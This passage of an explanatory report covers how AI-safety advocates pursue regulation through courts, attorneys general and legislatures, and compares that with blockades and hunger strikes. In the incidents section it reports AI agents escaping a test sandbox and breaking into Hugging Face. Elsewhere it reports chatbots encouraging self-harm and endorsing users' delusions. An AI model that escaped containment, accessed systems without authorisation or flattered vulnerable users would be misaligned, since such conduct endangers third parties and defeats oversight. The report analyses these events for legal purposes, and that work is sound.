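# How AI safety advocates use courts, constitutional argument and existing institutions to seek regulation

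## What legal channels are and who uses them

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofit groups asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit is part of a wider effort by people who fear serious harm from advanced AI to restrain its developers through courts, public officials, legislatures and the companies' own governance.

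Legal channels are lawful means of seeking change through institutions with power to decide. They include courts, legislatures, public enforcers such as state attorneys general, and corporate governance, meaning the votes and duties through which shareholders and directors control a company. Advocates use these channels to seek regulation of frontier AI, which covers the most capable models at a given time and the development of more capable ones. Incumbents are the companies that now lead the field and would bear the cost of new rules. Advocates may win a binding decision from an institution, or a concession, which is a change in conduct, structure or policy position that an incumbent makes under pressure, whether or not a court orders it.

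Direct confrontation is pressure by disruption outside those institutions, such as blockades, occupations and hunger strikes. Some acts are hard to classify as one or the other. A march with a city permit is lawful, but it works as a legal channel only to the extent that it influences legislators or enforcers. Blocking an office door is confrontation, but once prosecutors bring charges, the matter goes to court, where the defence can call witnesses and may argue necessity, the claim that a small crime was the only way to prevent a much greater harm. Judges often refuse to let a jury hear that argument. Companies also bring confrontations into court when they ask a judge to keep protesters away from their buildings.

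### The actors

Three of the groups concentrate on lawsuits. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) wants courts to hold developers to existing law. Its fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, puts catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology first. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) introduced LASST as the first impact-litigation nonprofit for safe AI. Impact-litigation groups choose cases for the precedent they may set as well as for the client. Tech Justice Law wants companies to answer for what their software does. Its *Ensuring AI Safety* starts from the premise that conduct that would be illegal for a person should not become immune because a program carries it out. In autumn 2024 the group filed a wrongful-death case for Megan Garcia against the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and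 Google. According to its *Policy in Action*, the Center for Humane Technology wants precedents on product liability, AI design and free speech, and has helped launch cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google.

Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group, wants judges to apply existing law to AI companies as they would to any other business. It litigates on many subjects because it believes lawsuits can deter wrongdoing, change policy and slow abuses of power (*Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). Heat Initiative, another of the November plaintiffs, wants to protect children from technology companies.

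The policy groups usually try to persuade lawmakers. Encode, founded by young activists, wants state and federal safety laws. It co-sponsored California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Alliance for Secure AI wants AI companies to meet the safety standards that apply to other industries. Irreplaceable wants a mass movement strong enough to win federal policy that prevents dangerous superintelligence, according to Idealist's *Irreplaceable*. Irreplaceable's education fund is the first-named plaintiff in the November suit. Two groups with political aims went to court in November, which suggests that they see lawsuits and bills as parts of one campaign.

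State attorneys general are their states' chief legal officers, and voters elect them in most states. They seek penalties and changes in conduct on behalf of their residents. Florida's James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, each in a court of their own state (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Democrats gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in the November elections, though the winners won't necessarily sue AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

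Some of the developers being sued also call for regulation. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called again for tighter rules on 30 November and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models, as Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. OpenAI objects to getting those rules through suits against itself. In *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Hindustan Times quoted its spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said the company would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". This position is convenient for a company that nine states are suing, but it is also a serious argument, since an order against one developer leaves its rivals free to continue. Google, Meta and SpaceX did not respond publicly on the day of the November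 filing.

Developers also use these channels. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law and has asked federal courts to strike down a California law on the disclosure of training data. Developers can also be sued for slowing down. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate case whose plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

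### The incidents of 2026

Many of the newer claims rest on events of the summer. In July, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test of two models, a swarm of the company's AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks without human direction at each step) escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, in The Pulse of NH, cites reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that about 700 agents took part. *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, in Business Today, notes that Anthropic and Google afterwards disclosed similar unauthorised access during tests. OpenAI accepts that the July breach happened and was serious, but its legal consequences are in dispute. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief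 for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists more intrusions, which are also disputed and remain allegations even where the plaintiffs cite press reports.

### Why groups with different fears file together

LASST, Irreplaceable and the Alliance for Secure AI mainly fear catastrophe from AI systems that nobody can control or that help someone build a biological weapon. Tech Justice Law, the Center for Humane Technology and Heat Initiative began with current harm to users, such as suicides after long conversations with chatbots, or AI-generated sexual images of children. Public Citizen works on both kinds of harm. It condemned Google in *New Lawsuit Against Google Over Suicide Underscores Deadly Danger of AI Chatbots* and has now asked for a freeze on frontier development.

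These camps have not been natural allies. Critics have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from injustices that AI already causes. The camps can also want different remedies. A safer chatbot might satisfy a bereaved parent but do nothing for someone who fears that humans will lose control of future models.

The summer's incidents narrowed the gap. Groups that feared loss of control had mostly forecasts to offer a court until July, when they could begin pointing to a break-in with a known date and victim. Both camps also face the same companies and can often use the same consumer statutes. Heat Initiative's chief executive, Brooke Istook, gave the group's own reason in the plaintiffs' joint statement, saying that protections for children would not be enough if companies built systems they could not control. The Orlando Advocate printed the statement as *Coalition of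 Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*.

The eight states' suits each combine the two concerns. The states allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, and they seek penalties. They also seek an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Alliances also form around narrower questions. LASST filed an amicus brief, an argument from someone outside the case, in a federal appeals court alongside child-safety advocates, entertainment trade associations and free-speech scholars to defend the California disclosure law against xAI.

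### The legal basics

A lawsuit needs a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles the plaintiff to sue the defendant over the conduct in question. Even grave danger is not enough by itself. Families who sue over a death can rely on product liability, negligence or wrongful-death law. Groups that want to stop frontier development rely mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which lets public and some private plaintiffs seek court orders against unlawful or unfair business practices. A plaintiff can show that a practice is "unlawful" by showing that it broke another law. LASST, which sued OpenAI in late September over the Hugging Face breach, bases its UCL claim on an alleged violation of California's anti-hacking law. The November plaintiffs also claim public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public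 shares, such as health or safety.

The plaintiff also needs standing, which means a sufficient stake in the dispute. Federal courts require a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a ruling could remedy. A risk to all of humanity fits this test badly, and the lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urged caution about suing before a disaster. Under the UCL, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but a public enforcer does not have to show any injury of its own. The nonprofits claim that they lost resources. LASST says it had to divert effort from its normal work to explain the July breach to regulators and the public, and the November plaintiffs make a similar claim.

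California's courts accept that argument more readily than federal courts do. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that staff time an organisation spends countering a practice that threatens its mission can count as a loss, provided the time did not go into the lawsuit itself. A year later, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the United States Supreme Court held that a group cannot gain federal standing just by spending money to oppose what the defendant does. This difference largely explains why LASST and the November plaintiffs chose a state court.

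Damages are money for harm already done. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a preliminary or temporary one applies while the case is pending. Before granting a preliminary injunction, the judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. For a frontier developer, that harm could include leaving a training programme worth billions idle. A private plaintiff under the UCL can obtain an injunction and the return of its money, but not damages, and only public enforcers can seek civil penalties. The November plaintiffs therefore seek an injunction that would bar more capable AI systems and prevent AI systems from directing research into them on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

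Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel documents and testimony from the other. For an advocate, it may be nearly as valuable as the judgment, because legislators and later plaintiffs could use the internal safety tests and executives' messages it uncovers. But defendants usually try to have the case thrown out before much discovery takes place, judges can keep commercially sensitive papers secret, and the defendant can demand the advocates' own files too.

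State courts hear most claims under state law. A defendant can move some cases to federal court, such as those that depend on federal law or involve parties from different states. If the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the federal judge ordinarily sends the case back to state court, and the parties may have spent months disputing which court should hear it.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is a risk to the whole effort because most of these claims come from state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute. The Trump administration has tried an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations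 on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave generally applicable law alone. Under that wording, a UCL or nuisance suit would probably survive, while state statutes written for frontier developers would be more exposed to preemption. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed to let more protective state laws stand.

### The routes compared

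The times below are rough ranges for American legal practice in general, since few AI cases have concluded. Even urgent requests can take time to resolve. Florida asked in September for an order against new OpenAI models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can yield | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit over past harm | An injured person, or the family of someone who died | Damages, a settlement, internal documents | One to three years, longer with appeals |
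| Suit to stop a practice | Under the UCL, a person or organisation that has lost money or property | An injunction; return of money | Weeks to months for a preliminary ruling; years for a final one |
| Public enforcement | A state attorney general; under the UCL, also some local prosecutors | Penalties, an injunction, a settlement with conditions | Months of investigation, then one to several years in court |
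| Charity oversight | An attorney general with authority over the charity; others can only petition in most cases | Conditions on a restructuring or on the use of assets | Several months to two years |
| Constitutional challenge to an AI law | A company or person whom the law burdens, or the federal government | A ruling that blocks the law or leaves it in force | Months for a first ruling; years with appeals |
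| Legislation | A legislator; in some states, voters by ballot measure | A rule for the whole industry | One session to several years, plus any delay before the law takes effect |
| Corporate governance | Shareholders who meet the holding rules, or directors | A vote, disclosure, a change of policy | About a year for a shareholder proposal |

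## Choosing legal channels over direct confrontation

Lawful routes are slow, and many advocates think little time remains. Someone who expects uncontrollable AI within a few years may doubt that a lawsuit filed today, and any appeals, will finish in time. A few people have responded by chaining office doors shut or going on hunger strike, but most organised groups have stayed with courts and legislatures.

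A lawsuit takes money and lawyers' time but rarely puts anyone at risk of arrest or jail. A blockade costs little to stage, but the people who take part face arrest, criminal records and occasionally jail. A judge can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an injunction, and a statute binds the whole industry, whereas a protest works only if an executive or official decides to respond. A blockade may make the news within hours while a suit waits months for its first ruling, but legislators still have to write and pass any law that follows.

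Courts can also decide a case without ruling on the danger that worries the plaintiff. Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission went to trial in 2026. According to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* explains that Musk lost because the jury found he had sued too late.

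Litigation can also be unpleasant for witnesses and outside groups. OpenAI asked the court to exclude testimony by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Musk's expert witness, calling him a "prominent AI doomer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Russell testified anyway. In 2025 OpenAI also served subpoenas on nonprofits that were not parties to the case, including Encode and a small watchdog called the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. The groups denied that he was and called the subpoenas intimidation.

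### The reasons people give

Advocates who prefer legal channels want court orders that a company cannot ignore and documents it would not hand over voluntarily. Some add that a lawsuit needs only a few parties and an existing court, whereas a worldwide pause needs agreement among many governments.

Advocates also want to be credible to people in office. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety and has testified before Congress, spoke in November 2026 at a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. The speakers and organisers, who included former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, urged the public to demand regulation. Participants hoped the new Congress would produce bipartisan support, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Lawful tactics suit that hope, because a campaign that needs both Florida's Republican attorney general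 and Democratic legislators in California has good reason to avoid acts either would feel obliged to condemn.

Supporters of confrontation argue that the danger is urgent. "We are in an emergency," wrote Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group StopAI, when he began a hunger strike in 2025. He sees blockades as a first step towards mass collective action. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety nonprofit Evitable, has compared AI companies' conduct to holding a gun to everyone's head, and he urges immediate nonviolent direct action. Protesters also need no cause of action or standing, so people who believe that existing law doesn't cover the danger can still block an entrance.

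Urgency is a reason to choose confrontation over litigation only if drawing attention leads to decisions faster than suing does, and there is little sign of that in the AI cases so far. If a court needs two years and the danger is one year away, a suit will fail, but so will a blockade unless it persuades someone who can act within the year.

### StopAI's blockades and the necessity defence

StopAI is a loosely organised group in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members expect AI development to end in human extinction and want a permanent international ban on it. Police have arrested several members since 2024 for blockades and other protests.

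On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. The company called the police. Officers told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain. Police arrested three people that day, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

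Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher and one of the group's lead organisers, became the first member to stand trial in the city. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that the defence had also subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify, but the court quashed the subpoena.

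California makes the necessity defense hard to establish. The state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), requires defendants to prove that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil and had no adequate legal alternative. They must also prove that they reasonably believed the act was necessary, did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided, and did not contribute substantially to the emergency.

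The hardest part of the necessity defence for a blockader is showing that no adequate legal alternative existed. Prosecutors can point to legal protest on the public sidewalk, to elections and now to the lawsuits that other advocates have filed. A defendant might reply that those suits are too slow to be adequate, but would then have to show that blocking one door for an afternoon could have prevented the harm. Each new suit against the developers probably makes the defence a little harder for blockaders to use.

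Federal courts are stricter still. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, which applies in the western states, lets a defendant argue necessity to a jury only if the evidence, read as favourably to the defence as possible, would establish every element. The same court held in *United States v. Schoon* (1991) that necessity never excuses indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law other than the one they are protesting. That rule would cover trespassing to oppose AI development.

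Kaufmyn's jury heard Russell testify about AI and convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespass with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to the Israeli report *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (ynet, 2026), the jurors did not accept that fear of superhuman AI justified breaking the law. Mishaan said that the judge later dismissed the business-interference count on First Amendment grounds. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and to fines that she could work off through 128 hours of community service. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that the judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, and that her lawyer planned to challenge the order. Her jail term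 was due to begin on 14 August 2026, almost eighteen months after the blockade.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters are allowed to endanger public safety as a means to an end. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026), the Human Rights Research Center condemned the imprisonment as a threat to peaceful protest. Both positions have some merit. The blockade was nonviolent, but a chained door is a hazard to people inside a building, and the police had offered the protesters a lawful place to stand a few feet away.

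Another Californian case, *People v. Hsiung*, leaves future defendants a narrower argument. According to a summary by Notice Registry, the appeal court ruled that an honest belief in necessity can negate the specific intent required for conspiracy or for trespass with intent to interfere. It also found that the trial court should have let the jury consider legal opinions that the defendant, an animal-rights activist, had obtained beforehand. One of Kaufmyn's convictions was for trespass with intent to interfere, so the reasoning could help a StopAI member in a similar position, but it would not excuse offences that require no such intent.

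Penalties can be much heavier elsewhere. Seven people who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in a 2024 protest over Palestine faced felony charges. A San Francisco jury convicted them of several misdemeanours, but the felony counts ended in a mistrial (David, *Golden Gate Bridge pro-Palestine protesters convicted on most charges, but felonies fail*, 2026). British courts have been harsher. Activists who planned to disrupt Manchester Airport received up to 30 months in prison, and one of them, Ella Ward, had already spent ten months in jail awaiting sentence (Index on Censorship, *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill*, 2025).

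### Hunger strikes, occupations and lawful rallies

Reichstadter began his hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025, taking water, vitamins and electrolytes. He wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to AI development. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if its competitors did the same. He stopped within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat, according to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days without a reply from Amodei.

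A year later Amodei did call on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are a much more obvious cause than the hunger strike, which no public evidence connects to his call.

Several confrontations at AI companies had little to do with fears of losing control of AI. On 10 August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office, and police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the protest. One student organiser spoke of jobs, drinking water and technology companies' money in elections, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. On 9 November police arrested five people who had blocked an employee entrance at Anthropic's New York office.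 The organisers, including Climate Defenders and New York Communities for Change, objected to Anthropic's planned stock-market listing and feared that inflated AI valuations could crash the economy, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building new* in Tom's Guide. The nonprofits sued to freeze frontier AI three days later, but the timing doesn't show that the protest and the suit were part of one campaign.

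Volunteers founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 to seek an international pause on the most powerful AI systems, and the group keeps its demonstrations within the law. In June 2025 its British members staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused the company of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety information it had promised at a summit in Seoul. PauseAI then organised an open letter making the same complaint, which 60 British parliamentarians signed that August. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The letter did not compel Google to act, but it won legislators' support for a specific complaint that PauseAI had raised in a street protest.

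The November rallies at Anthropic's headquarters included both speeches and direct confrontation. Kokotajlo and the other speakers at the first rally called for regulation. At noon StopAI took over, and its members sat down in front of the entrance. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request. Both groups told KTVU that they wanted to raise public awareness and to see Congress regulate the industry.

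StopAI itself has been turning to legislators. Kaufmyn said after her sentencing that the group had begun demonstrating at San Francisco's City Hall because officials there "need to stop those companies". She hoped to persuade the city's supervisors, starting with one she knew from her years at City College. The shift had started before the court ordered her to stay away from OpenAI.

### Does a radical wing help the moderates?

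Militant groups may help or hurt a group that avoids direct confrontation. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Militants may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they may discredit everyone who shares their cause.

In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines studied the effect by tracing the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. Moderate groups such as the National Urban League received far more money as Black militancy grew during the 1960s, much of it from foundations, corporations and the federal government. Two groups that became more radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality, lost outside support. Haines concluded that white funders were backing moderates partly as an alternative to the militants. The timing fits this explanation, but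 Congress also passed major civil rights laws in those years, and some donors may have been rewarding success.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and a preregistered one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group in the same movement, whose aims and tactics varied. Support for the moderates rose when the second group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, but not when it had only a radical agenda. The moderates seemed less extreme by contrast, and participants identified with them more.

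The militants do not share that benefit. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments in which people gave less support to movements that used more extreme protest. Together, the two papers suggest that disruption can help a separate moderate organisation while harming the one that carries it out. Both rely on what people say shortly after reading a description, which may not predict whether they donate or how they vote.

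*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from real protests. The researchers surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no control group, and the COP27 climate summit overlapped with the protests, so the protests may not explain the whole change.

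Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined how Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected voting. Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near nonviolent protests, and estimated that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. StopAI's blockades are nonviolent, like the protests that Wasow linked to Democratic gains. But a movement's reputation can depend on individual members. In late 2025 one StopAI member disappeared after police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI, and Gazetteer SF noted that this made national news, while the group's ordinary events did not.

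No comparable experiment on AI protest seems to exist, and the climate results may not carry over. A contrast effect requires an audience that has heard of both groups. Just Stop Oil was famous in Britain, whereas only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, attended StopAI's press conference on the morning of Kaufmyn's trial. The audience must also be able to tell the groups apart, which may have been hard on Anthropic's listing day, when the lawful rally and the blockade happened at the same address and appeared in the same news report. A useful experiment would describe the November lawsuit to all participants, tell only some of them about a blockade, and measure support for the plaintiffs and for an actual bill.

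### The British suffrage campaigns

British campaigners for women's votes faced the same choice over several decades. They tried the courts early, but in *Chorlton v Lings* (1868) judges held that the law gave women no right to vote in parliamentary elections, so only Parliament could grant it.

Members of Millicent Fawcett's National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, the suffragists, petitioned, lobbied and held lawful marches. The union had more than 50,000 members by 1914. Emmeline Pankhurst founded the Women's Social and Political Union in 1903, and its members, the suffragettes, moved from interrupting meetings to smashing windows and setting fire to empty buildings. Many went on hunger strike in prison, where the authorities force-fed them.

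The militants' effect on Parliament is difficult to isolate. In May 1911 a limited suffrage bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons by 167 votes. In March 1912, weeks after suffragettes had broken windows across London's West End, a similar bill failed by 14 votes. Some members of Parliament blamed the window-breaking, but Irish Nationalists had their own reason to vote against the bill. They feared that a dispute over suffrage would endanger Irish home rule. Fawcett's organisation then made an electoral alliance with the Labour Party. The suffragettes suspended militancy when war began in 1914, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification.

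Martin Pugh argues that the suffragists had already won over most members of Parliament before militancy began, and that the suffragettes cost the cause support. Sandra Holton gives much of the credit to the alliance with Labour. June Purvis defends the suffragettes' contribution, and other defenders add that ministers did not want militancy to resume after the war. These historians disagree partly because they are explaining different things. The suffragists could show they had persuaded individual members, but favourable majorities had produced no law because successive governments would not make time for a bill. The suffragettes' defenders think disorder made the question urgent enough for a government to act. The war changed the franchise debate for men as well as women, so nobody can know what either wing would have achieved without it.

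### Which route suits which circumstances

Legal channels suit a campaign when there is an identifiable victim, a statute fits the conduct, the company alone holds some of the evidence, and the demand is precise enough to write into a court order. The Hugging Face break-in met many of these conditions. Even an advocate who expects disaster soon has reason to ask for a temporary order if a judge might grant one.

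Confrontation makes more sense when no law covers the conduct, officials have refused to listen, and the public would probably sympathise if it knew. It also helps if the target can grant the demand alone. Amodei could have agreed to meet Reichstadter, but he could not end AI development at other companies. Organisers should choose tactics whose penalties the participants understand and accept, since the necessity defence is unlikely to protect them.

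Legal action and direct confrontation are most likely to reinforce each other when different organisations pursue them and the moderates have a bill or lawsuit ready when attention arrives. PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind roughly followed this pattern, although the protest that preceded it was lawful. Keeping the organisations separate also matters in court, because a nonprofit that coordinates its suit with a blockade may have to give the defendants its correspondence with the blockaders during discovery. A judge considering an injunction would then read about the blockade.

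## Suing over harm that has already happened

People injured by an AI product, and bereaved families, rarely have trouble establishing standing, because they have plainly suffered a loss. To win damages, they have to prove that the company is legally responsible for it. Safety advocates support such suits partly because a court that decides whether a developer is liable for a chatbot's part in a suicide will have settled questions that would come up again after worse harms, such as an AI-assisted attack.

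### What the plaintiff has to show

The plaintiff must first show that the defendant had a duty, meaning a legal obligation to take care. American law does not generally require anyone to prevent another person's suicide, though a hospital may have to if the patient is in its custody. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died, conceded that the company never had custody of him. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida still found a duty in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Florida law imposes one on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk, and Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers before they released the app.

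The plaintiff must next prove fault or a defect. In a negligence claim, this means showing that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, for example by cutting short its safety tests. Breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in itself. Four of the families suing OpenAI rely on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

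In a strict product liability claim, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective but need not show that the company was careless. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists defects of manufacture, design and warning. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a cracked brake disc, and the category seldom fits a chatbot that works as its maker intended. The families therefore concentrate on design and warnings.

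California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, make this argument about ChatGPT. Under the second test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and the company must justify the design once the plaintiff has shown that it caused the injury. A family might argue that the chatbot should have ended any conversation about suicide. The company can reply that cutting off a person in crisis is also dangerous, and that the features the family objects to help millions of other users.

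A failure-to-warn claim alleges that a company did not disclose dangers it knew about or should have known about. It succeeds only if a warning would have changed what happened. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app, and Conway accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed. A parent who had ignored a warning or already knew the risk would probably lose on this claim.

The plaintiff must also prove causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defect or carelessness, and that the link is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. Damage is usually easy to prove when someone has died, but it can be harder for people who survived a delusion or an addiction. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court dismissed gambling-addiction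 claims because New York law requires a physical injury in product cases.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products, not services, and the older cases concern things like cars and water heaters. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. Parents who blamed a video game or a set of Dungeons & Dragons books for a death lost on this point.

Conway relied on a narrower line of cases about apps. A Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product in a case where the plaintiff blamed its distracting design for a car crash. Courts elsewhere had split over whether social media platforms were products. Conway decided that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from the app's design and not from the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia could therefore claim that the app did not check ages, gave users no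 way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms.

This line is harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft. If a model has learned to agree with its users, a reply that endorses a delusion is both a design choice and a piece of content. The families suing OpenAI call the general tendency the defect and offer the individual replies as evidence of it. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the outcome would depend on whether a court accepts that description. That seems too strong. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would end the strict liability claims, but a family could still sue for negligence and try to prove that the company was careless.

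### Whether the user's own act breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieved everyone else of responsibility. Many now make an exception when the defendant's conduct was careless because it created a risk of suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reported that the company told the court any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* reported that Google, commenting on a suit over its Gemini chatbot, said Gemini had referred the user to a crisis hotline several times.

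Those referrals help the defence, but they are also evidence that the system detected a crisis and continued the conversation. In many states, juries can also reduce the award by the user's share of responsibility, so a claim can still succeed if the user was partly at fault.

When a user attacks an innocent person, the company can blame the attacker. OpenAI faces several suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*) and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting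 Claims Still Fail*).

Families of people shot in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 have a stronger argument about what OpenAI could have foreseen. They accuse the company of failing to tell the police about the alleged shooter. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

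The shooting cases may matter more for catastrophic risk than the suicide cases. Like the shooters, someone who used a model to build a biological weapon would be a criminal third party, so a broad ruling for OpenAI in Florida would help a developer sued after such an attack. It would help less after an event like the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's own agents did the damage and there was no outside criminal to blame.

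### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for children 12 and over. Garcia alleged that within months he was addicted to conversations, some of them sexual, with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024, he fatally injured himself moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

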